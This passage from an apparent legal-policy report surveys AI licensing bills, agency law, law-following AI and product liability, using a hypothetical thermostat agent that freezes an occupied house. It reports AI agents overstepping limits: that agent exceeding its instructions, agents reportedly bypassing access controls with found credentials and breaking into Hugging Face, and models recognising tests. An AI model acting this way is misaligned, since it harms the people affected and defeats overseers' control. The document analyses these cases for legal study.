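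Licensing is also hard to reconcile with open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot recall a model from thousands of private computers or monitor what people do with it, so a licence that required either would amount to a ban on open release. Such a ban would concentrate AI in a few companies, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. Supporters of licensing can reply that somebody should check a model before its release because the release is irreversible. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, whom *Frontier AI Regulation* quotes, wanted government to be able to stop the free sharing of models above a certain size and capability. Most open models would fall below a sensible threshold, at least at first. But capable models become cheaper to build, and people can now download models that outperform GPT-4, which the senators gave in 2023 as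 an example of a model that needed a licence.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Models would not have to pass the tests. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing.

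Several proposals from 2026 would let companies release models by default but give the government the power to stop a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws.

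*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. It would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend $100 million a year on training, combining a model threshold with a company threshold.

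OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that many other AI leaders also saw a role for governments that autumn, though it was unclear how much oversight they would accept. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge.

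The burden of proof matters most in doubtful cases. Suppose government testers examine 20 new models, find 14 safe and 1 dangerous, and cannot tell about the other 5. Under a licensing law, only the 14 safe models reach the public. Under Anthropic's draft, 19 probably do, because the department could not show a judge that the 5 doubtful models met the standard for blocking them. If models get better at recognising tests, there will be more doubtful cases, and who bears the burden of proof will matter more than the exact wording of the safety standard.

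Two proposals go further than the 2023 ones. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new agency existed. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework that would require every AI company to hold a charter modeled on those of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones from a new authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a heating firm that adapted an AI agent for its thermostats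 would need a charter.

### Whether any government licenses frontier models

The White House opposes mandatory licensing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework set up by President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 as voluntary. The framework includes secret government benchmarks and a period for reviewing models before release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a clause under which the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

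Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff, and the company responded by disabling the models for all customers, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

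The Center for American Progress calls the administration's actions a de facto licensing regime. That may describe their effect, because a developer that fears a sudden shutdown has good reason to ask permission first. But a licensing law would normally give the developer published criteria, a written decision and a way to appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the government for acting in private on criteria the public has never seen, and calls for Congress to legislate.

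Congress may not require licenses soon. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, but AP found no consensus on the main elements of a law, and Trump prefers "self-policing". In the EU, even the most capable models do not need approval before release.

China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, a company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and register the service. In practice, officials test models before launch, mainly for political and other forbidden content. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally does not need this approval, however capable the model is.

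## Agency law is applied to AI agents, 2024 to 2026

Hardly any AI agent needs a licence, so lawyers usually work out who is responsible after something has happened. Many turn to agency law, even though the Restatement treats software as its user's tool. Courts have long used one set of rules to decide which of an agent's contracts bind the principal and another to decide which of the agent's accidents the principal pays for. The contract rules are easier to apply to software.

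### Contracts

Suppose the heating company also lets its AI agent buy up to 50,000 euros' worth of gas a month, and the agent orders 80,000 euros' worth. If the law treated the agent like a human buyer, the supplier would have to rely on apparent authority, as in Chopra and White's fuel example. The supplier could reasonably believe that the company allows such orders if it had filled similar ones for months and received payment each time, but not if it had seen the limit in writing.

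A company can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. According to Mondaq's law-firm overview, a principal who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the heating company learns of the order and burns the gas anyway, it will probably have to pay. But ratification requires knowledge, and a company whose software places 5,000 orders a month may not know about any particular one.

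Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract without anyone reviewing it. Gervais and Nay (2026) explain in *The Phantom Agent* that the necessary intent comes from the company's decision to use the system for transactions.

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction later. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own statements. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

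The tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It did not need agency law to reach this result, and its reasoning is close to DeMott's view of software as a tool. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a false statement, so it offers limited guidance on an AI agent that takes an action, such as shutting off someone's heating.

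### Accidents

Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment. That scope can include acts the employer did not authorize. A delivery driver has no authority to speed, but if he hits a pedestrian while speeding between deliveries, his employer has to pay.

The heating company never authorised its AI agent to freeze a house. An agent must interpret instructions reasonably, and no reasonable employee would think that "cut energy costs by 10%" included shutting off the heating in an occupied house during a frost. But an employer is not excused merely because an employee did the job in a way nobody approved. An employee who shut off the heating would still have been doing the company's work, however badly, and the company would owe the customer 25,000 euros. Chesterman's objection that agency law fails when a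 system exceeds its authority is therefore weaker for accidents than for contracts.

One problem with comparing software to an employee is that an employer pays for harm the employee causes only if the employee has committed a wrong. Software has no legal duties, so it can't be negligent. Negligence law already compares people's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest that courts could judge an AI agent's conduct the same way and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Their general principle is that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent.

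Another problem is that companies generally don't pay for accidents caused by independent contractors, such as an outside plumber who decides how to do the work. An AI agent that receives a goal and chooses its own methods looks like the plumber. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on control, companies could avoid it by failing to control their programs. A court could prevent this by treating every AI agent as an employee, but it would do so mainly to get a better result, since the agent might be a contractor under the usual test of control.

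The company may also be liable for its own carelessness. Under the Restatement, a principal is responsible for harm caused by negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The customer's chances depend on which comparison the court accepts:

| How the court treats the AI agent | What the customer has to show | Who probably bears the 25,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
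| As a tool | The company was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it | The company, if it should have set a minimum temperature |
| As an employee | A reasonable person doing the job would have left the heating on | The company, even if it supervised the AI agent well |
| As an independent contractor | The company was careless in choosing or supervising it | The customer, if the AI agent had a good record and the company took sensible precautions |

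In each case, the same rule applies to the 18,000 euros of property damage and the 7,000 euros for illness. The customer might do better to sue the developer for a defective product, but that claim doesn't depend on agency law.

### Wrongs that require intention

Some legal claims require proof of more than carelessness. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. If a language model invents a criminal record for a senator, there may be no person who knew about the statement. Ayres and Balkin worry that companies could escape liability in such cases simply by using AI.

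They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires a human state of mind, courts would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Requiring a state of mind protects human speakers, who might otherwise keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit, but a program has no such fear.

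A developer that could be sued for every careless error might make its model refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because other people want to listen. That is true, but this developer was only careless, and the law excuses a newspaper for a careless mistake about a senator.

Ayres and Balkin compare a language model that defames someone to a defectively designed product, although their paper's title uses the word "agents". They would require developers to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and warn users. Their approach combines the idea from agency law that people are responsible for what acts on their behalf with product law's standards for what those people should have done.

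Gervais and Nay also think the law can deal with AI agents without deciding whether they have minds. They separate three questions: whether a system is a legal person (status), who the law treats as having done and intended what the system does (attribution), and what regulation, liability rules and insurance should apply (governance). Courts already attribute intentions without establishing what anyone actually thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who said he had sold his farm as a joke had to go through with the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he meant it. Companies can also be guilty of crimes, although they have no minds.

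Gervais and Nay ran two experiments on whether AI agents keep pursuing an objective through a series of failures, and whether they come up with negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. They use the results to argue that a system's behaviour can be a long way from what a person told it to do. Mondaq's summary of their article lists five factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional:

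- how far it went beyond its instructions;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- where it was operating, and whether vulnerable people were involved.

The thermostat software went well beyond its instructions in a dangerous situation, but a single shutoff is little evidence of persistence. The case for intention would be stronger if the software had shut the heating off again every time the customer turned it back on. The factors have no assigned weights and are not yet a recognised legal test.

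A finding of intention could also hurt the customer, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder intended. The customer might then win a stronger claim against a company that can't pay it. Gervais and Nay would let courts treat conduct as intentional for one legal purpose and not another. That should help, although an insurer might still dispute the claim.

### The principal and the supplier

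The heating company is the most obvious principal, because it gave the instruction and could switch the software off. The customer lived with the results but gave no instructions. The developer's position is less clear. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Christina Lee uses the term "shadow principals" for developers who continue to influence an AI agent after somebody else has started using it. For instance, a developer might use settings that the user never sees to make a shopping agent favour retailers that share revenue with the developer. Lee argues that agency law has no category for such developers, and proposes adapting its duties to include them.

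An AI supplier can also be the agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs at companies that used it. In 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, it gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (November 2026) still cited the case only for the 2024 ruling.

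Agency law fits this case more easily because Workday is a company, so it can agree to act for an employer, appear in court and pay damages. US discrimination statutes also expressly cover an employer's agents, so it is uncertain how far the reasoning extends beyond those statutes. If the thermostat developer ran the software on its own servers and took over decisions about heating, a court might treat the developer as the heating company's agent and the software as the developer's tool. The customer could then have a claim against both companies.

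The heating company also lost 30,000 euros in contracts. A human agent owes the principal care and competence, so a company can in principle sue an agent whose carelessness loses it business. It can't sue software, so its best option is usually a claim against the supplier, which their contract may rule out. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest AI providers now tells business customers in its terms that they are "solely responsible" if its AI makes a mistake. Under such a term, the heating company would probably bear both this loss and the 25,000 euros it owed the customer.

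The customer never agreed to those terms, so they do not prevent a claim against the developer. According to Mondaq, courts may also scrutinise a disclaimer by a company that designed or controlled the AI agent. A large buyer could get the supplier to promise to cover such losses, but a small heating company often has to accept the standard terms.

Kolt would instead assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. The developer could have built in a minimum temperature, and the heating company knew which houses were occupied. This suggests dividing the loss between them, though his test does not determine the proportions.

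### Loyalty and information

Agents must also be loyal. They may not secretly profit from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, or use the principal's confidential information for themselves. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But for-profit companies build them, and an AI agent might collect a user's data to train another model or write advertisements. Users may not know about the conflict of interest.

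Companies often use bonuses and penalties to keep human agents loyal. These incentives work when the agent understands the job but is tempted to do something else. Kolt argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, and a bonus does not help software that has misunderstood its task. Building an AI agent to care about its own money would also create the conflict of interest that the duty of loyalty exists to prevent.

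Agents must also tell their principals any important facts the agents know or should know. Kolt points out that researchers are still trying to establish what a language model "knows" and whether it reports this accurately. AI agents do have some advantages over human agents, because their designers can make them record everything they do and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with an employee.

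Agency law is harder to apply when one AI agent gives work to another. Under the Restatement, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal appears to have agreed, or in an emergency when the agent can't reach the principal. AutoGPT, an early AI agent from 2023, could already create other agents to help with its tasks. If the thermostat software passed the decision about each house to a separate AI agent, the heating company would know less about what was happening and would have to stop every agent to be sure the shutoffs had ended.

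Even perfect loyalty would not have protected the customer, because the AI agent was saving money for its principal. Kolt therefore wants AI agents to consider other people's interests as well as the user's. He leaves open whose interests should count and how to balance them, which is a large part of the problem.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, drew on the same idea of loyalty in the AI AGENT Act, a draft bill he released for comment in June 2026. According to a summary quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, an AI agent with access to a user's most sensitive data would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee or lawyer would. Users would have to authorise what an AI agent may do, within a defined scope, and could withdraw their permission. The AI agent would have to keep records, and the Federal Trade Commission would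 maintain a registry of trusted AI agents.

The bill mainly covers AI agents that shop, book and manage accounts for consumers. It would deal directly with the shopping agent that favours its developer's partners. The heating customer would probably gain much less, because the thermostat software was working for the company.

### Limits in the software

Desai and Riedl use agency law to list what can go wrong, and take most of their solutions from computer science. Software usually communicates with other software through an application programming interface, or API, which accepts some requests and rejects others. For example, a thermostat's API could reject any setting below 12 degrees while a house is occupied. An AI agent limited to this API could not make the change, whereas a human employee can break a rule and be punished later.

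They also want developers to train AI agents to respect duties of loyalty and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from current work on alignment (making systems act in line with human values). They recommend that an AI agent explain its plan before acting. If the heating company had received a list of the houses about to lose heat, someone might have noticed that one of them was occupied.

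This is more practical than trying to punish software, and it would probably have prevented the accident. But it works only if somebody has thought of the minimum temperature and the AI agent has no other way to act. The second condition is harder to ensure if the agent can browse the web and run code. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI admitted its own agents got past access controls in 2026 using exposed login details they had found. Explanations also help less if a model's written reasoning does not reflect what it is doing.

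### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Agency law assumes that there is a principal to find. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, start from the possibility that there might not be. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how they borrowed from medieval English law, which regulated dangerous dogs through their owners, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", meaning how far a responsible person or company can control them. Most of these examples come from Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, an interview with Weinstock:

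| | Clear owner | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an AI agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: an AI system that helps to prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: an untraceable AI agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

The scheme might classify the same thermostat software as a Pomeranian in July and a pit bull in January. This is useful because the software can need closer supervision when the weather changes.

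However, the idea of domestication combines control of a system with responsibility for it, and one can exist without the other. Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf problem. The AI agents were out of control, but they belonged to OpenAI, so they were more like escaped pit bulls. Calling them wolves would make it too easy for a company that wanted to deny responsibility for them to do so.

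Weinstock imagines that thousands of layers of AI agents could give each other instructions until nobody can connect the result to a person, or that AI agents could keep running long after their users have forgotten them. He proposes digital "dog tags" that identify a system's owner and permissions. The tags would help only if websites and banks refused to deal with AI agents that lacked them, because criminals would be unlikely to tag their agents voluntarily.

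For AI agents that nobody can trace, Weinstock suggests liability like a corporation's, perhaps with an industry-funded insurance pool, which could compensate victims without making the agents legal persons. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who says that nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, extending the 2018 open letter's point about companies. An untraceable AI agent would have no human officeholder to act through.

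### AI agents that obey the law themselves

Most of these proposals make a person or company responsible for what an AI agent does. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that developers build AI agents for high-stakes work to refuse to break the law, even if their principal orders the violation or would benefit from it. The proposal concerns systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. Such a system could read the law, keep up with changes and ask for help in difficult cases, so a programmer would not need to translate every statute into code.

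Most laws apply to persons, so software that does something that would be a crime for a human has not broken the law, and an instruction to obey the law might mean very little. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons. If a statute barred AI agents from entering computer systems without permission, a court could decide whether an agent had breached that duty, and a separate rule could make its developer or deployer pay. The agent would not need property or the right to sue. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this "legal actorship" and looks to Spanish law for an existing model of a legal actor that is not a full legal person.

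The case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest in government. A human official can refuse an illegal order, and others may refuse to help carry it out. A government that replaced those officials with AI agents that obeyed every order would lose that protection. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed to break it, before governments entrust them with power.

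But laws are often vague, and they conflict between countries. In an earlier article that Kolt quotes, Gervais and Nay conceded that teaching AI agents the law would cover most everyday situations but never the cases that need a court. An AI agent that refused whenever the law was unclear would be useless for much ordinary business. If it instead resolved every doubt in its principal's favour, it would offer little protection. A law can also be unjust. In a country that bans criticism of the government, a law-following AI agent might refuse to help a journalist, or might report the journalist to the authorities.

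It is also unclear whether developers can build such a system and prove that it works, since models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. More than forty scholars worked on the idea at a workshop in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises their discussion without claiming a consensus.

The frozen house would be a hard case for this approach because there may be no statute that specifically forbids a heating company from turning down a thermostat. The AI agent would have to apply the general duty to take reasonable care, which means working out that people were at home and might get hurt. An agent that could do that reliably would probably have left the heating on without being told to follow the law. A specific rule, such as a minimum temperature in occupied homes, would be much easier for the agent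 to follow and for an inspector to check.

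## Courts and legislatures extend product liability to AI, 2024 to 2026

The lack of a minimum temperature is also a plausible design defect, so the customer in the cold house could sue the developer. That claim depends on whether software counts as a product, and the EU has now decided that it does.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive and requires member states to write its rules into national law. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

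### Software as a product that can be defective

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on a user's device or a remote server, and its developer is a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover bad advice in an e-book.

The thermostat software is easy to classify because it did something to a house, but a chatbot is harder. If the heating company's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that it is safe to cover an air vent, the AI system is a product, but its answer looks a lot like information. It is unclear from the directive how courts should treat that answer.

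Under the directive, a product must still provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, which was the 1985 test, and now also any safety that the law requires. Courts have to consider what the public at large may expect, not what a particular customer expected or what the developer wrote in the manual. Warnings therefore give a developer only limited protection, and instructions saying that the software "may occasionally switch off heating" would not make it safe.

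Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Recital 32 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) states that a manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals explain a law and do not create duties, but judges use them to interpret it. This one makes it difficult for a developer to avoid liability by arguing that an AI agent's behaviour was unexpected.

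The court must still decide how safe the agent's behaviour should have been. Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht, points out that the usual test examines a product's condition, whereas AI products behave, and the law has standards of behaviour only for persons. Her abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), proposes a new category of "risk management defects". Something like this would suit the case of the frozen house, because a court could ask whether the developer had identified frost as a danger and limited what the software could do about it, without having to define reasonable behaviour for a thermostat.

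### What the customer has to prove

The customer must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The developer has most of the evidence, but once the customer presents enough to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose what is relevant, within limits that protect trade secrets, and to present it in a form she can understand. She would want the software's logs, the instruction it received, and any tests the developer ran in cold weather.

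The court then presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use, such as a glass bottle exploding.

The thermostat software probably isn't high-risk under the AI Act, so it has few AI-specific rules to break, which makes it harder for her to rely on breach of a safety rule. She could call the shutoff an obvious malfunction, but the developer would reply that the software saved energy, as it was told to.

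A separate presumption is designed for cases like hers. If the technology's complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. Suppose her expert thinks there is a 60% chance that a software fault caused the shutoff and a 40% chance that the boiler failed on its own. In a country whose courts demand a high degree of probability, she would normally lose, but under the directive 60% may be enough unless the developer can prove otherwise. She does not have to explain how the AI system works inside, or why its workings make her case hard to prove.

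### Who pays, and for what

The developer is liable as the manufacturer. If it built the AI agent on another company's model and the model was defective, the claimant can claim the whole sum from either company. The model's maker could avoid liability by proving that the fault was in the agent's design, for instance because nobody had given it a minimum temperature. If both companies are outside the EU, she can claim from an importer or a representative within it.

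The heating company only used the software, so it is normally not liable under the directive unless it sells the system under its own name or substantially modifies it without the developer's consent. If it has done neither, she has to sue it for negligence under national law. The developer cannot reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the heating company should have been watching. It also cannot rely on a contract that makes the heating company "solely responsible", because no contract can limit liability toward the injured person.

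| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? |
|---|---|
| 18,000 euros of damage from burst pipes | Yes, if a private individual owns the damaged property and doesn't use it solely for business |
| 7,000 euros for illness | Yes, and medically certified psychological harm would count too |
| Family photographs on a computer that the water ruined | Yes, including the cost of recovering them, unless a free backup exists |
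| 30,000 euros in contracts that the heating company lost | No, because the claimant is a company and the loss is purely financial |

So the customer can claim all 25,000 euros. If her home insurer has already paid her, the insurer can take over the claim. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), the new directive removes the 1985 directive's 500-euro threshold for property damage and largely excludes software sold purely between businesses. The new rules don't cover discrimination either.

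Developers used to have a good defence if a product was safe when sold and the fault arose later. The new directive removes this defence for software that the developer still controls, including software it can update. A developer also remains liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. These rules fit AI agents well, since their developers can usually modify them long after the sale.

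The defence most likely to matter is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Under the directive, the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, not the developer's own knowledge. A developer of AI agents will argue that no existing test could have revealed this particular shutoff, while the customer will argue that everyone knows such systems misread instructions and that this tendency is the defect. Recital 32 supports her argument, but no court has yet ruled on how it affects the defence. Member states may also remove the defence for specific kinds of product if they can show a public interest in doing so.

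### The directive that the EU abandoned

In September 2022, the Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, to presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*. If the customer showed that the heating company had supervised its software carelessly, she might still struggle to prove that better supervision would have prevented the shutoff. The presumption would have helped her with that step.

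In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that this came just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI rules at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects had already looked doubtful. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Some lawmakers and governments tried to save it, but Kroet's *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (2025) reported in July that they had failed. The official notice followed in October.

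Calls for liability rules resumed a year later. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links them to recent incidents with AI agents, including harm during testing, before the system was sold. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended its decision to withdraw when Parliament debated the global governance of AI on 22 October 2026.

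Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the split. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold the manufacturer liable. She wants an act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

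Neither side describes the law quite accurately. The new product liability directive already covers an AI system that burns down someone's house, just as it covers a faulty charger that does the same. The AI Act cannot replace liability rules, because it gives victims no right to compensation. The gaps are in protection for businesses, compensation for purely financial losses, and liability for harm caused during tests. If an AI agent escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, the developer can argue that it never put the agent on the market, and the directive does not compensate companies in any case. The old proposal would have only partly filled these gaps, because it would have made fault easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation.

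Member states can still write their own rules for fault-based claims. Italy's AI law of September 2025 instructed the government to write such rules, including on who bears the burden of proof.

### Britain considers the same step

Great Britain still uses a law from 1987 that implemented the old EU directive. On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission opened a consultation on changing it. Law Commission's *Product liability* sets out the provisional proposals, which would make software and AI systems products however companies supply them. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make its recommendations late that year. The government can ignore them. Northern Ireland, however, has to implement the EU directive, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*

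The Commission also asks whether AI models should count as products in their own right, as Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) reports. This would matter most for general-purpose models that other companies build into their systems.

Its most original idea concerns evidence in cases where proof is exceptionally difficult and the claimant has an arguable case. The defendant would have to either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50%, or take on the burden of proving that the product was not defective. Legal 500's *AI, Apps, And Algorithms* (2026) notes that the EU directive contains nothing similar.

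In the heating example, accepting the defect would cost the developer 12,500 euros. If fighting cost 4,000 euros, and losing meant paying the full 25,000 as well, fighting would make financial sense only with at least a 66% chance of winning. A developer with good test records would often fight, and one with poor records would usually settle. This seems sensible, although a customer with a strong case might lose half her compensation because the evidence was technical. She would still have to prove causation, for which the Commission proposes no presumption.

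### Chatbots in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of the directive, and state law mostly determines what counts as a product. Duffourc's abstract gives the example of an online gambling application that was a product in one state but not in another.

The best-known AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to go ahead. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions in the conversations.

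The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Conway said she was not prepared to hold that it was speech at that stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Her ruling shows that a claim like this can survive a motion to dismiss, but it does not bind other courts, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

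The distinction she drew also appears in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate the wrong ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might also be a product. A chatbot can resemble the encyclopedia in one reply and the chart in the next. An AI agent that changes a thermostat is much closer to the chart, so the speech defence should matter less as systems move from producing text to taking actions.

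In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective, that OpenAI failed to warn users, and that it was negligent. OpenAI denies causing his death and has argued that he misused ChatGPT by getting around its safety measures. Under product liability law, this defence depends partly on whether such misuse was foreseeable. The case had not gone to trial by early 2026.

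A federal statute could remove the uncertainty about what counts as a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but it has not become law. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. A company that uses an AI system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability.

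### The case for strict liability, and the case against it

Supporters of product liability for AI usually begin with fairness between industries. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, often complains that American sandwich shops face more safety rules than AI developers. On this view, AI companies are asking for special treatment and should have to explain why someone injured by software deserves less than someone injured by a toaster.

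There is also an economic case for strict liability. Suppose the thermostat software serves 10,000 homes and freezes four of them a year, at 25,000 euros each, even though the developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, those four households bear the 100,000 euros of damage, whereas under strict liability the developer pays and can add 10 euros to each customer's annual bill. According to Marks & Clerk, the Law Commission says one of the original reasons for the 1987 Act was that manufacturers can absorb and spread losses better than individual consumers can.

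A developer can reduce the risk of harm without predicting the exact act, by giving the software fewer permissions or selling it only to companies that have an engineer on call. Leicht objects that a developer cannot prevent what it cannot predict. If these precautions are not enough, strict liability gives the developer a reason to sell less of the product. Negligence doesn't, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the accidents that remain.

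Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that liability for AI should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose the developer could add a minimum temperature for all 10,000 homes for 100,000 euros, or 10 euros a home, while monitoring by 20 heating companies would cost 20,000 euros each, or 40 euros a home. On Sharkey's view, the developer should then bear the liability. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complains in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that the law lets developers pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to identify risks.

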